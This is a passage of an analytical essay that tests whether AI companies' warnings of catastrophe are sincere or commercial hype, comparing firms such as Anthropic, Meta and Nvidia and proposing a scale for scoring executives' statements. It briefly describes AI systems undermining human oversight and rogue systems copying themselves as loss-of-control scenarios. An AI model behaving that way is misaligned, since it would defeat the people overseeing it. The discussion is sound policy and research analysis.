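# Why Some AI Companies Warn of Catastrophe and Others Dismiss It: A Test of the Hype Hypothesis

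## Are AI companies' warnings a sales pitch? The claim and the reply

Leaders of several companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have said publicly that the technology could kill everyone or take control of the future away from people, yet they continue to build it. Leaders of other companies, with just as much money at stake in AI, call such warnings overblown or say nothing about the danger. Many observers have concluded that the warnings are a kind of advertising, since a product that might end civilisation must be powerful. This is the hype hypothesis, which holds that AI companies warn of catastrophe mainly because the warnings serve their commercial or political interests.

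Eight companies matter most to the argument. Anthropic makes the Claude models, describes itself as a public benefit corporation, and filed in October to list its shares on Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and its DeepMind unit develops the Gemini models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok chatbot. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and trains its own large models. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing and was an early backer of OpenAI. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models. Amazon runs large online retail and cloud-computing businesses.

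### What the warnings are about

Catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly defines it as consequences that are "widespread and difficult to reverse" and could threaten humanity's long-term survival.

Such a catastrophe could come from misuse, as when a terrorist group gets a model's help in making a pathogen, or from loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) treats loss of control as a kind of malfunction. According to the report, AI systems would need both the ability and the tendency to undermine human oversight, and people would have to deploy them somewhere they could do harm. Experts disagree about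 how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A chief executive could therefore be sincere in either warning of catastrophe or dismissing it.

A trained model amounts to a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Some companies release models with open weights, meaning they publish that file so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Meta did this with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek with its R1 model, whereas Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and sells access. Bengio and colleagues credit open weights with real benefits, especially for researchers and poorer institutions that could never afford to train such a model themselves. But a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them, and users can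 remove the safeguards. So an opinion about how dangerous AI is quickly becomes an opinion about whether a rival's way of releasing models is acceptable, which is one reason to wonder about motives on every side.

### Who calls it hype

In May 2026, Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist and Meta's former AI chief, told people not to listen to chief executives, because they stand to gain from exaggerating how powerful their products are (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*). LeCun has a stake too, because he now chairs AMI Labs, a company building AI of a different design, and its prospects depend partly on today's leading models being less impressive than their makers say.

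The BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote about this claim in an April 2026 article called "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Bender also argues that they distract from the harm the companies are already doing to the environment and to workers. The columnist Olson called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has also suggested ulterior motives for the warnings.

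The most developed political version of the claim is Kayser-Bril's (2026) *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making. It starts with tobacco executives, who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research whenever anyone produced evidence of harm. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives are doing something new by flooding the debate with possible future dangers so that present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small. His main evidence is timing. In spring 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new models, which no executive then observed, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about extinction. By September the President of the European Commission was repeating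 the statement's words, and a few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

The timing fits the hypothesis about as well as it fits the possibility that executives were simply alarmed that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, a model much stronger than its predecessors. Kayser-Bril also remarks that not even the nuclear industry tried to win people over by talking up its own potential for disaster, which he takes as a sign of how novel the trick is. It could equally be a sign that frightening people is usually bad for business. In that case, a company's decision to do it needs some further explanation, and sincerity is an obvious candidate.

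*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes a more careful claim: a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, was responding to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned in public and insisted that his colleagues' fear of extinction was no marketing stunt. Serazio suggests that an AI able to wipe out civilisation could surely handle work emails too. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares at enormous valuations, and that companies worth that much need to be selling the most powerful technology in history.

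This claim is about the effect of the warnings, and it could be true even if everyone who issues them is sincerely worried. The hype hypothesis is about why people issue them. Evidence that fear sells would make a sales motive more plausible but wouldn't establish it, though critics often infer the motive from the effect. Critics also disagree about whether the warnings are meant to win customers, investors or gentler regulation.

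The companies' conduct raises suspicion at least as much as theory does. Companies that warn of catastrophe are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up the development they warn about, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says critics see this as "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". The same article partly defends the companies because they work with unreleased models weeks before anyone else sees them, so some of their warnings concern progress that outsiders cannot yet check. That is a fair point, but accepting it requires trusting the companies, which their critics have already decided not to do.

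### The model that was too dangerous to release

The suspicion that AI companies' warnings are a sales pitch is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI would withhold the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and publish a much smaller one instead. OpenAI was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, spam and phishing. These are forms of misuse far less serious than mass death or loss of control, so the announcement is a precedent for the hype charge but was not a warning of catastrophe. It also invited anyone excited about cutting-edge language models to apply for a job. OpenAI called the decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

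OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, giving the biggest first to selected research partners. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, questioned in MIT Technology Review whether the release deserved all the fanfare. In August OpenAI still thought malicious use of a mid-sized version might change its release plans, but it kept to them and published the full model, including the weights, in November. Readers in a survey had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Research partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

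Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since conceded in *Our principles* (2026) that the fear about GPT-2 was "a misplaced worry", though he says the company learned from it to release its models step by step.

The episode shows that people at an AI company can overestimate a danger in a way that makes their work look impressive. It is weak evidence that they were insincere, because OpenAI ended up giving the model away and published the findings that undercut its own concern, which would be odd for a publicity stunt. The memory of it still matters, partly because some of the same people have since done something similar. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Jack Clark, another of its founders, both helped write the 2019 announcement. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make a model called Claude Mythos Preview generally available. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics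 Institute opens with that decision as an example of an industry that talks about danger to hold off regulators.

### The reply from the companies that do not warn

The fullest reply to all this came in December 2024 from the journalist Garrison Lovely, whose book *Obsolete* is the subject of Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). By then the charge had spread well beyond the critics on the left who had popularised it; the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance had advanced versions of it too. Lovely (2024), in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, noticed that the people making it quoted the same few executives and paid little attention to the rest of the industry. His argument runs roughly as follows:

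1. If warnings of catastrophe served the AI industry's interests, most of its leaders would warn.
2. Most of its leaders do not warn.
3. So the warnings are probably not just a sales tactic.

Lovely supports the first premise by pointing to how much these companies stood to gain. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, each worth more than a trillion dollars. Together they accounted for half of all growth in the S&P 500 share index in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Nvidia's market value alone rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. If talk of extinction inflates the value of AI, these companies benefit.

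For the second premise, he reviewed what the companies' leaders had said. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had all acknowledged a risk of extinction, but among the heads of the giants, he found that only Musk had done so explicitly. The leaders of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia had mostly dismissed the idea or talked only about AI's benefits.

Lovely adds evidence that tech leaders see talk of danger as bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Lovely also saw Altman and Amodei sound more optimistic as their companies grew. He thinks the founders of the leading AI companies cared about the danger long before they had investors, lawyers and regulators to think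 about, and that commercial pressure has since been pushing them towards silence. He backs this with a private message from an employee at one of the companies, who had talked to most of the people involved and thought the concern was usually genuine. An anonymous employee vouching for colleagues is weak evidence, and the behaviour of the companies that stayed quiet is better evidence.

### What readers objected

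The most damaging objection in the comments on Lovely's essay was that it answers a claim about the industry but not about individual leaders, some of whom may cynically exploit fears that other people sincerely hold. The commenter's example was Altman, whose conduct would make sense if he had used the danger to win money and support for OpenAI, then played it down once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely largely agreed. He guessed that Altman had meant what he said about the danger in 2015, before OpenAI existed, but accepted that the company had probably gained more from talk of the danger than anyone else.

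This objection considerably weakens Lovely's argument. If a few people used the fear for gain while most companies preferred not to hear about it, the result would be the same pattern he found. His argument works well against the idea of a coordinated Big Tech plot, but much less well against the idea that one ambitious founder is doing this.

Another reader complained that Lovely had counted the wrong people, because the charge of hype is usually aimed at the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, not the executives of Amazon or Apple. Lovely accepted that the case for hype is strongest at those three companies. The second premise depends on which companies count as part of the industry. Few leaders of the most valuable technology companies of 2024 had warned of catastrophe, but the leaders of the three top model developers all had.

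A third line of criticism concerned market strategy. One reader quoted research on lobbying by two organisations with close ties to Microsoft. GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, argued that regulators should leave open-source AI alone, while OpenAI argued that developers should not openly release models above a certain level of capability. Each position suited the organisation that took it, and the reader suggested that statements about catastrophe might also follow companies' interests. Lovely liked the idea and added that talking about extinction might help a small company attract talent and attention, then become a liability once the company is large. That is plausible, but if self-interest can explain warning, softening and dismissal alike, defenders of the hype hypothesis need to say in advance which company will do which, or no statement could count against it.

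### Two weak points

Lovely's first premise assumes that the companies have similar incentives, but they may not. A company that sells access to its own models might profit from a reputation for building something frighteningly capable, and might also welcome rules that hinder free alternatives. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone and has more to lose from anything that slows construction. If so, Nvidia's silence is weak evidence of what is profitable for Anthropic. Those who dismiss the danger would also have a motive to do so, so there is no good reason to treat their statements as a neutral baseline for judging the warnings.

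The second premise assumes that the split between companies is real and lasting. Even in 2024, it was less clear than a list of names suggests. Lovely listed Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, among those who dismiss the danger, citing his June 2023 remark that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. A reader then pointed to a February 2023 interview in which Nadella called runaway AI "a real problem" if it happened. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, has spoken of an existential risk, but he mainly means misuse, and he wants the United States to race China to build the technology. Whether either man counts as a warner depends on the quotation chosen and the danger in question.

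Companies' positions have since shifted in more than one direction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale mentioned existential risk only briefly, "downplaying the danger quite a lot". If talk of extinction attracts investors, a prospectus is where one would expect to find it, though Mowshowitz thinks the company also wanted to sound as normal as possible. In September 2026, Microsoft's leaders moved towards the warning side, which complicates any argument that rests on the company's reluctance to warn.

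Both weak points can be tested against evidence, and comparing companies is a reasonable way to do it. The comparison can show why people speak as they do, but not whether AI is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, insist on this distinction in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Whether a danger is profitable to talk about doesn't determine whether it is real. Motives bear only on how far to trust an executive's word. Even if every warning from every AI company were a cynical invention, readers would still have to examine the technology and what researchers with nothing to sell say about it.

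## What each version of the hype hypothesis predicts

People who accuse AI companies of warning about catastrophe for gain usually allege several motives at once. Bode writes in *Selling You The End Of The World* that executives want their software to look more capable than it is, and that they want to scare lawmakers into passing rules the executives get to write. Bode adds that the warnings make a company look ethical and help it dodge blame for bad products. Any of this could be true, but each motive would lead different companies to warn. For example, a company could want to impress investors without caring whether its rivals can afford a licence, or want to hide a scandal without any particular need to look powerful. Testing the accusation means taking each motive separately and working out which companies should be warning if it is the real reason.

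### Five commercial motives

The advertising version holds that warnings sell AI because danger implies power. Critics call this "criti-hype", a word that Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) credits to Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Warnings also bring free publicity. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, remarks that most companies would pay dearly for a tenth of the press coverage that frightening predictions get. But if warnings sell AI in general, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta should be issuing them alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. So should Nvidia, whose chips are worth more when people expect AI to become more powerful. This version rules out the most possible outcomes, so it is the easiest to test.

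What the hype hypothesis predicts also depends on whom the hype is meant to persuade. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with people letting AI organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. So companies don't seem to invoke extinction when they advertise to ordinary customers. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, names a more likely audience, the press and potential investors. The hypothesis then predicts more specifically that companies raising money from outsiders should warn most, and most loudly while they are raising it.

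Regulatory capture means shaping rules so that they protect established companies from competitors. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* pointed out that businesses often want the protection of regulation, as London's weavers did when they got a clause about cloth into Magna Carta. The title refers to American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the laws sent them customers. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei rejected the charge, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

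The economics behind the charge are sound. Complying with rules has large fixed costs, which *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) notes big companies can bear more easily than small ones or newcomers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes companies turning "public fears into private moats". Even *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which argues for regulating the most advanced models, concedes that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences. The capture version therefore predicts that market leaders will warn of catastrophe and ask for expensive rules, while the companies behind them object.

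A test has to specify in advance which companies are the leaders, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic lead in models but Google and Microsoft have far more money to spend on compliance. The warnings should also come with a request for a particular rule that hurts rivals more than it hurts the company asking. A company that wants licensing rules needs lawmakers to be frightened enough to require licences but not so frightened that they ban the product. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has already proposed a ban on superintelligence, which a company pursuing this strategy would not want. Companies can also lobby for convenient rules without mentioning catastrophe. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Google and Microsoft pressed the European Union to regulate businesses that build on general-purpose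 models instead of the companies that make them.

According to the distraction version, companies talk about future disasters to draw attention away from harms they are causing now. Kayser-Bril claims that Elon Musk did something similar when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to derail California's plans for high-speed rail. Companies with more to hide have more reason to distract, so Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, should warn most, since both were recently in court over whether they had designed addictive products. Anthropic, a young company with no social network, should have less need to warn. The warnings should also come in bursts, whenever journalists or legislators take up a present harm.

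There is decent evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe would distract people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe without consistently lowering concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that these results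 weigh against distraction in individuals but notes that they leave open what happens to funding and to regulators' attention. The results also don't rule out intent, since an executive could attempt a distraction that doesn't work.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assessed each premise of the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and found the argument largely unsupported. For each alleged effect of talk about extinction, such as executives dominating policy debates, they asked whether the effect existed, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They also point out that frightening policymakers would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because it would probably lead to more of it. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so they are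 not neutral either.

A subtler motive is brand differentiation, in which a company tells everyone that AI is dangerous and that it is the careful developer they can trust. This works best when rivals are not saying the same thing, so it predicts that one or two companies will warn and the rest will show little concern. Most technology leaders do not warn, which is strong evidence against the advertising version but is consistent with this one. Identical warnings from every company could refute the differentiation version, because they would distinguish nobody. So could a company warning while admitting that its own models were as dangerous as anyone else's, because the warning would not set it apart. This version also predicts that once a large rival starts warning too, the original warner will start looking for another selling point.

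The last commercial motive is recruitment. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* mentions, as something separate from hype, the possibility that chief executives are pandering to worried researchers. If so, every company that competes for those researchers should warn of catastrophe, including Meta and xAI, while a company that mainly rents out computers has less need to. The companies that warn should also have real safety teams, because staff can see whether the work exists. This explanation works only if many talented people were already afraid of AI, so anyone who proposes it concedes that the companies did not invent the fear.

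### Explanations that compete with hype

Three other explanations could produce a difference between companies. The first is business model, specifically how much of a company's income depends on selling access to its own AI models. If this matters, OpenAI and Anthropic should warn, companies that earn their money from advertising, chips, software or cloud computing should not, and a company's tone should change when its sources of income do. This explanation overlaps with the hype hypothesis, because a business model can supply the motive for advertising or capture, but it makes a narrower claim about which companies have that motive.

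If open weights are the explanation, companies that publish their weights should dismiss catastrophic risk, and companies that keep them private should be freer to warn. If a company stops publishing its weights, its dismissals should soften.

Leaders' earlier beliefs could explain their current views without any commercial motive. If so, leaders should be as worried or unworried about AI as they were before they had money in it, even if they change employers or a different view becomes more profitable.

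Plain sincerity, the idea that executives say what they think, predicts that a leader will tell investors, legislators and employees much the same thing. By itself, it doesn't predict whether that leader will warn of catastrophe or dismiss it. It may predict that companies training the strongest models will warn more than others, since they see the newest systems first, but what they see might just as well reassure them.

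Some critics think the companies' warnings can't be sincere, because sincere people would stop. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Dear AI Companies* that a company that believed its own warnings would halt at once and spend everything it had on stopping the others. This leaves out a common argument, which Jacobin describes without endorsing: if conscientious people don't build the technology, worse people will. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, that the chief executives are scared of what they are about to build and want something to defuse the race, though they generally don't believe that is possible. This reasoning may be self-deception, but it still predicts that someone who races only because others are racing should welcome a binding agreement for all of them to slow down.

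| Explanation | Who should warn | Who should dismiss or stay silent | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Every company that profits from belief in AI's power, including Nvidia | No company with AI to sell | Big sellers of AI dismiss the danger |
| Regulatory capture | Market leaders, while asking for costly rules | Followers, who object to those rules | Leaders warn but fight the rules, or followers ask for them |
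| Distraction | Companies most exposed over present harms, such as Meta | Young companies with fewer scandals | The most exposed companies dismiss |
| Brand differentiation | One or two companies that claim to be safer | Most of their rivals | All warn alike, or the warner makes no claim to be safer |
| Recruitment | Companies competing for worried researchers, including Meta and xAI | Companies that need few such researchers | Companies court these researchers while mocking their fears |
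| Business model | Companies that depend on selling access to their own models | Companies living on advertising, chips, software or cloud computing | Companies with similar income differ, or income changes and tone does not |
| Open weights | Companies that keep weights private | Companies that publish weights | Companies with private weights dismiss, or publishers warn |
| Earlier beliefs | Companies whose leaders worried before they had a stake | Companies whose leaders did not | Leaders' views change when their stakes do |
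| Plain sincerity | Whoever believes in the danger | Whoever does not | Leaders tell different audiences different things |

Most of the explanations in the table predict that Anthropic warns, so its warnings, which attract most of the accusations, are close to useless for deciding between them. Meta's behavior is much more informative, because the advertising, distraction and recruitment explanations predict that it warns, whereas its business model and history of publishing weights predict that it does not. The advertising and business model explanations also make these opposite predictions about Nvidia.

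### Dismissal can be self-interested too

Each commercial motive for warning of catastrophe has a matching motive for dismissing it. Companies more often advertise by reassuring people, and Newport recommends this when he asks AI companies to behave like normal consumer businesses and affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage. By calling the danger imaginary, a company can also fight burdensome rules, present itself as sensible and those who warn as hysterical, and recruit engineers who find talk of doom embarrassing.

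Distraction can also work in reverse, with a company pointing to AI's current problems to draw attention away from catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues recount that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said AI's current problems deserve our full attention. Critics of the industry say much the same thing, and nobody supposes they say it to help Meta. A Meta executive could say it sincerely or to steer regulators away from rules for the largest models, and the wording would be the same either way.

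If anything, history gives more reason to suspect companies that dismiss risks than companies that warn of them. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives typically minimised the risks of their products. A reader of Newport's essay similarly pointed out that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew of a grave danger and worked hard to conceal it. AI companies have also been accused of concealment. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company's silence might therefore mean that its leaders see no danger, or that they see one and prefer not to discuss it.

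The table therefore has to cover dismissals as well as warnings. If self-interest explains dismissal, the companies with the most to lose from regulation or public fear should dismiss the risk most firmly, and should change their position when they no longer have the most to lose.

### Comparing companies

A natural way to choose between these explanations is to compare two companies that differ in only one respect and see whether they speak differently. The philosopher John Stuart Mill described this in 1843 as the method of difference. If two cases differ in only one circumstance, and the effect appears only where that circumstance is present, then the circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it. Meta and Google look like a promising pair. Both make most of their money from advertising and both train large models, but Meta became known in AI for publishing its models' weights,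 while Google keeps those of its main Gemini models private. If Google's leaders acknowledge a risk of extinction and Meta's dismiss it, open weights might be the reason.

The two companies also differ in who runs them. Google bought DeepMind, whose founders were thinking about the danger long before the purchase, so their earlier beliefs could explain the contrast just as well. This is a confound, a factor that varies together with the suspected cause and could produce the same pattern. Comparing all eight companies involves many confounds. Four yes-or-no features, such as business model, open weights, earlier beliefs and market leadership, can combine in sixteen ways, so at least half of the combinations have no example. The companies are also not independent, since Microsoft backed OpenAI and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

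Mill's method also demands more than companies can supply. Lieberson, in *Small N's and big conclusions*, lists what researchers must assume when they apply it to a few cases:

- The cause always produces the effect.
- Nobody has measured anything wrongly.
- There is only one cause.
- Causes do not interact.

All four look doubtful here. Satya Nadella has given conflicting interviews, so his views could easily be measured wrongly. Nvidia might dismiss catastrophe because it sells chips, and another company because its founder has always found the idea silly. Publishing weights might make a leader dismissive only if that leader wasn't already worried.

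Mill himself knew the limits of such comparisons. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity*, quotes him mocking people who ask how something can have contributed to one country's prosperity when another country prospered without it. It would be the same mistake to treat Nvidia's success as proof that warnings aren't profitable.

A comparison of only a few cases can still be strong if they are very closely matched, as with neighbourhoods in East and West Berlin, according to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The notes also distinguish cases from observations. No two AI companies are as closely matched as those neighbourhoods, but one company provides many observations over the years. Microsoft has the same history and mostly the same leaders before and after a change of tone, so comparing the two periods gives a closer match than comparing Microsoft with Amazon. Anything else that changed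 in the meantime, including the technology, remains a confound.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

Sekhon addresses the weaknesses of Mill's method by thinking in probabilities. In one example, Theda Skocpol had argued that foreign threats cause revolutions, and Barbara Geddes assembled data that seemed to refute this. The data did refute Skocpol if the claim was that a threat always produces a revolution, or that no revolution can happen without one. But they supported Skocpol if the claim was only that threats make revolutions more likely. A motive for warning surely just makes warnings more likely too, so one company that has the motive and keeps quiet does not refute the explanation.

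Surprising evidence makes an explanation somewhat less believable, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. Suppose that Nvidia dismisses the danger. That is surprising if talk of catastrophe sells AI, but not if executives say what they think and many engineers think the danger is overblown, so the ratio favours sincerity over advertising. When the evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is one and the evidence should not change anyone's mind, however striking it looks. The probability that a hypothesis is true also depends on how plausible it was to begin with, so two people can agree on the ratio and still disagree about whether Anthropic's warnings are sincere.

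The best-known fact in the debate is that some companies warn of catastrophe and others don't. This is strong evidence against the advertising explanation, but it hardly helps distinguish brand differentiation from sincere disagreement, because both predict a split. Telling those two apart requires other evidence, such as whether the companies that warn claim to be safer than their rivals, and what they say when they have nothing to sell.

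### When every pattern counts as confirmation

A successful prediction supports a hypothesis only if it could have failed. Critics of AI companies can easily avoid failure by switching between versions of the hype hypothesis. They can call a company's warnings advertising, and call softer warnings an attempt to calm investors before a share sale. They can treat a call for regulation as an attempt at regulatory capture, and opposition to regulation as proof that the fear was never real. Axios observes that almost every version of the companies' pitch sounds suspicious, including the claim that today's AI will transform people's lives, which puzzles many listeners when they compare it with their own experience. Each suspicion may be reasonable, but together they mean that nothing a company says or does could count in its favour.

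Swoboda and colleagues describe the same problem in the argument that every existential risk from AI depends on human frailty. Its defenders can answer any counterexample by finding some frailty further back in the chain of decisions, which makes the claim trivially true and uninformative. "Every statement by an AI company serves its interests" becomes trivial in the same way if "interests" is defined broadly enough. A hypothesis that fits five different patterns equally well also gives each of them only a modest probability, so observing one of them supports it only weakly.

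Some versions of the hypothesis already contradict each other. Sacks says that Anthropic's talk of danger is meant to bring about regulation, while the article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that such talk prevents it. Both could be right about different companies or different times, but then each needs to specify which company and when. Brand differentiation is likewise worth keeping as a hypothesis if its supporters say beforehand which company is selling safety, to whom, and what it will do once its rivals start warning as well.

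Defenders of the companies also find explanations for conflicting behavior. When a chief executive warns of catastrophe, they call it honesty. When the same person goes quiet, they blame lawyers and investors, and when the company speeds up, they blame competition. These explanations may be correct. In 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", yet *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* says that he left this threat out when he addressed Congress in 2023. Someone who thinks he is sincere can attribute the omission to commercial pressure. But commercial pressure could explain nearly any omission, so anyone who relies on it should be able to name one that it would not explain.

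## How to score what a company says about catastrophe

The explanations in the table can be shown to be wrong only if someone establishes what each company has said before arguing about why it said it. Leaders of large companies talk so often that a reader who has already decided that the warnings are hype, or that they are sincere, can find quotations to support that view. To avoid this, a scorer has to set the rules for collecting statements in advance, score every statement that meets them, and only then look for a pattern.

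### Whose words count, and from when

A company's position should come from statements by its chief executive, any founders who still work there and its chief scientist, and from official documents such as policy papers and testimony to legislators. Each of these sources gets its own score. Google needs at least two scores because Sundar Pichai, who runs the company, and Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, talk about AI very differently.

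Remarks by other employees belong in a separate column. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly agreed with him. Fortune (2026) quoted Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that his colleague Samuel Marks made similar comments, but in a personal capacity. Counting these remarks would hardly change Anthropic's score, since its chief executive has said much the same. But at a company whose leaders are silent, one outspoken researcher could raise the score to the top of the scale. Such remarks are better evidence about the recruitment explanation, because they show what staff believe.

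Scorers should also check what job the speaker held when making the statement. Alexandr Wang co-wrote a 2025 paper saying that rogue actors could use superintelligent AI to engineer bioweapons, and later joined Meta as its chief AI officer. The paper is evidence of Wang's earlier beliefs but not of Meta's position.

Scorers should give each calendar year its own score so that changes are visible, and split 2026 at the start of September, when Microsoft's leaders changed their tone. To limit cherry-picking, they can choose the material before reading it, for example each chief executive's longest essay or shareholder letter of the year, all testimony, and the two longest interviews. They should report both the most common score and the full range.

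Finally, the record should show whether the speaker volunteered a remark, was answering a question, or was legally required to disclose it. The hype hypothesis is that companies spread fear for gain, so an essay that a chief executive chose to publish is much better evidence for it than a reluctant answer to a senator. The same distinction matters for dismissals, since an executive who keeps raising extinction unprompted to mock it may also have a motive.

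### The scale

The scale runs from 0 to 4, according to how much danger the speaker admits. Four of the examples come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI developers on safety. The example for 0 comes from the previous winter's edition.

| Score | Position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Denies the danger or calls it negligible | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called worries about existential risk "complete B.S." in 2024 |
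| 1 | Says nothing about catastrophe | Pichai, discussing AI's risks in connection with a 2026 summit, mentioned the digital divide and changes to work |
| 2 | Admits misuse only | Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that worrying about bioweapons made sense, but put deception by AI among "longer-term theoretical risks" |
| 3 | Admits loss of control | OpenAI proposed "containment playbooks" in 2026 for rogue AI systems that copy themselves |
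| 4 | Names extinction or gives a probability of catastrophe | Elon Musk told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all" |

A score of 1 requires an occasion when the speaker could reasonably have mentioned catastrophe. Pichai was already talking about risks, so his omission is some evidence of what he believes. Silence from Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, is almost no evidence, because he hardly speaks in public and, according to a Reuters report cited by the Future of Life Institute, Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval.

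A stated probability of catastrophe earns a 4 only if the speaker treats catastrophe as a real possibility. Someone who puts the danger at one in a billion is dismissing it and should get a 0. Scorers also need to write down what the probability refers to. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives Dario Amodei's estimate as a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. The institute describes his figure of about 25% as the chance of "catastrophic outcomes", which could include much less severe outcomes.

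If an executive says only that current chatbots are safe, the remark shouldn't count as a 0, because the executive hasn't denied that later systems could be dangerous. Hubinger, for example, said that the risk from current models was low but that he was worried about future systems that AI itself had helped to build.

The scores are only a ranking, so averaging them would be misleading. If Pichai scores 1 and Hassabis scores 3, an average of 2 would mean that Google acknowledges only the risk of misuse, a position neither of them stated.

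The score excludes warnings about jobs. Amodei has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and Musk has said that it will replace all jobs. These predictions involve neither mass death nor a loss of human control. They are also much better advertising than warnings of extinction, because an employer can hear them as a promise to cut the wage bill. Including them would make warnings of catastrophe look more commercial than they are.

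### Scoring policy separately

A leader can accept that AI might kill everyone and still oppose slowing down, perhaps because a less careful rival would take the lead. Calls for policy therefore need their own scale:

- **0: opposes binding rules.** Meta lobbied against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models.
- **1: takes no position, or supports voluntary measures only.** xAI took no public position on SB 315, an Illinois bill on frontier AI safety.
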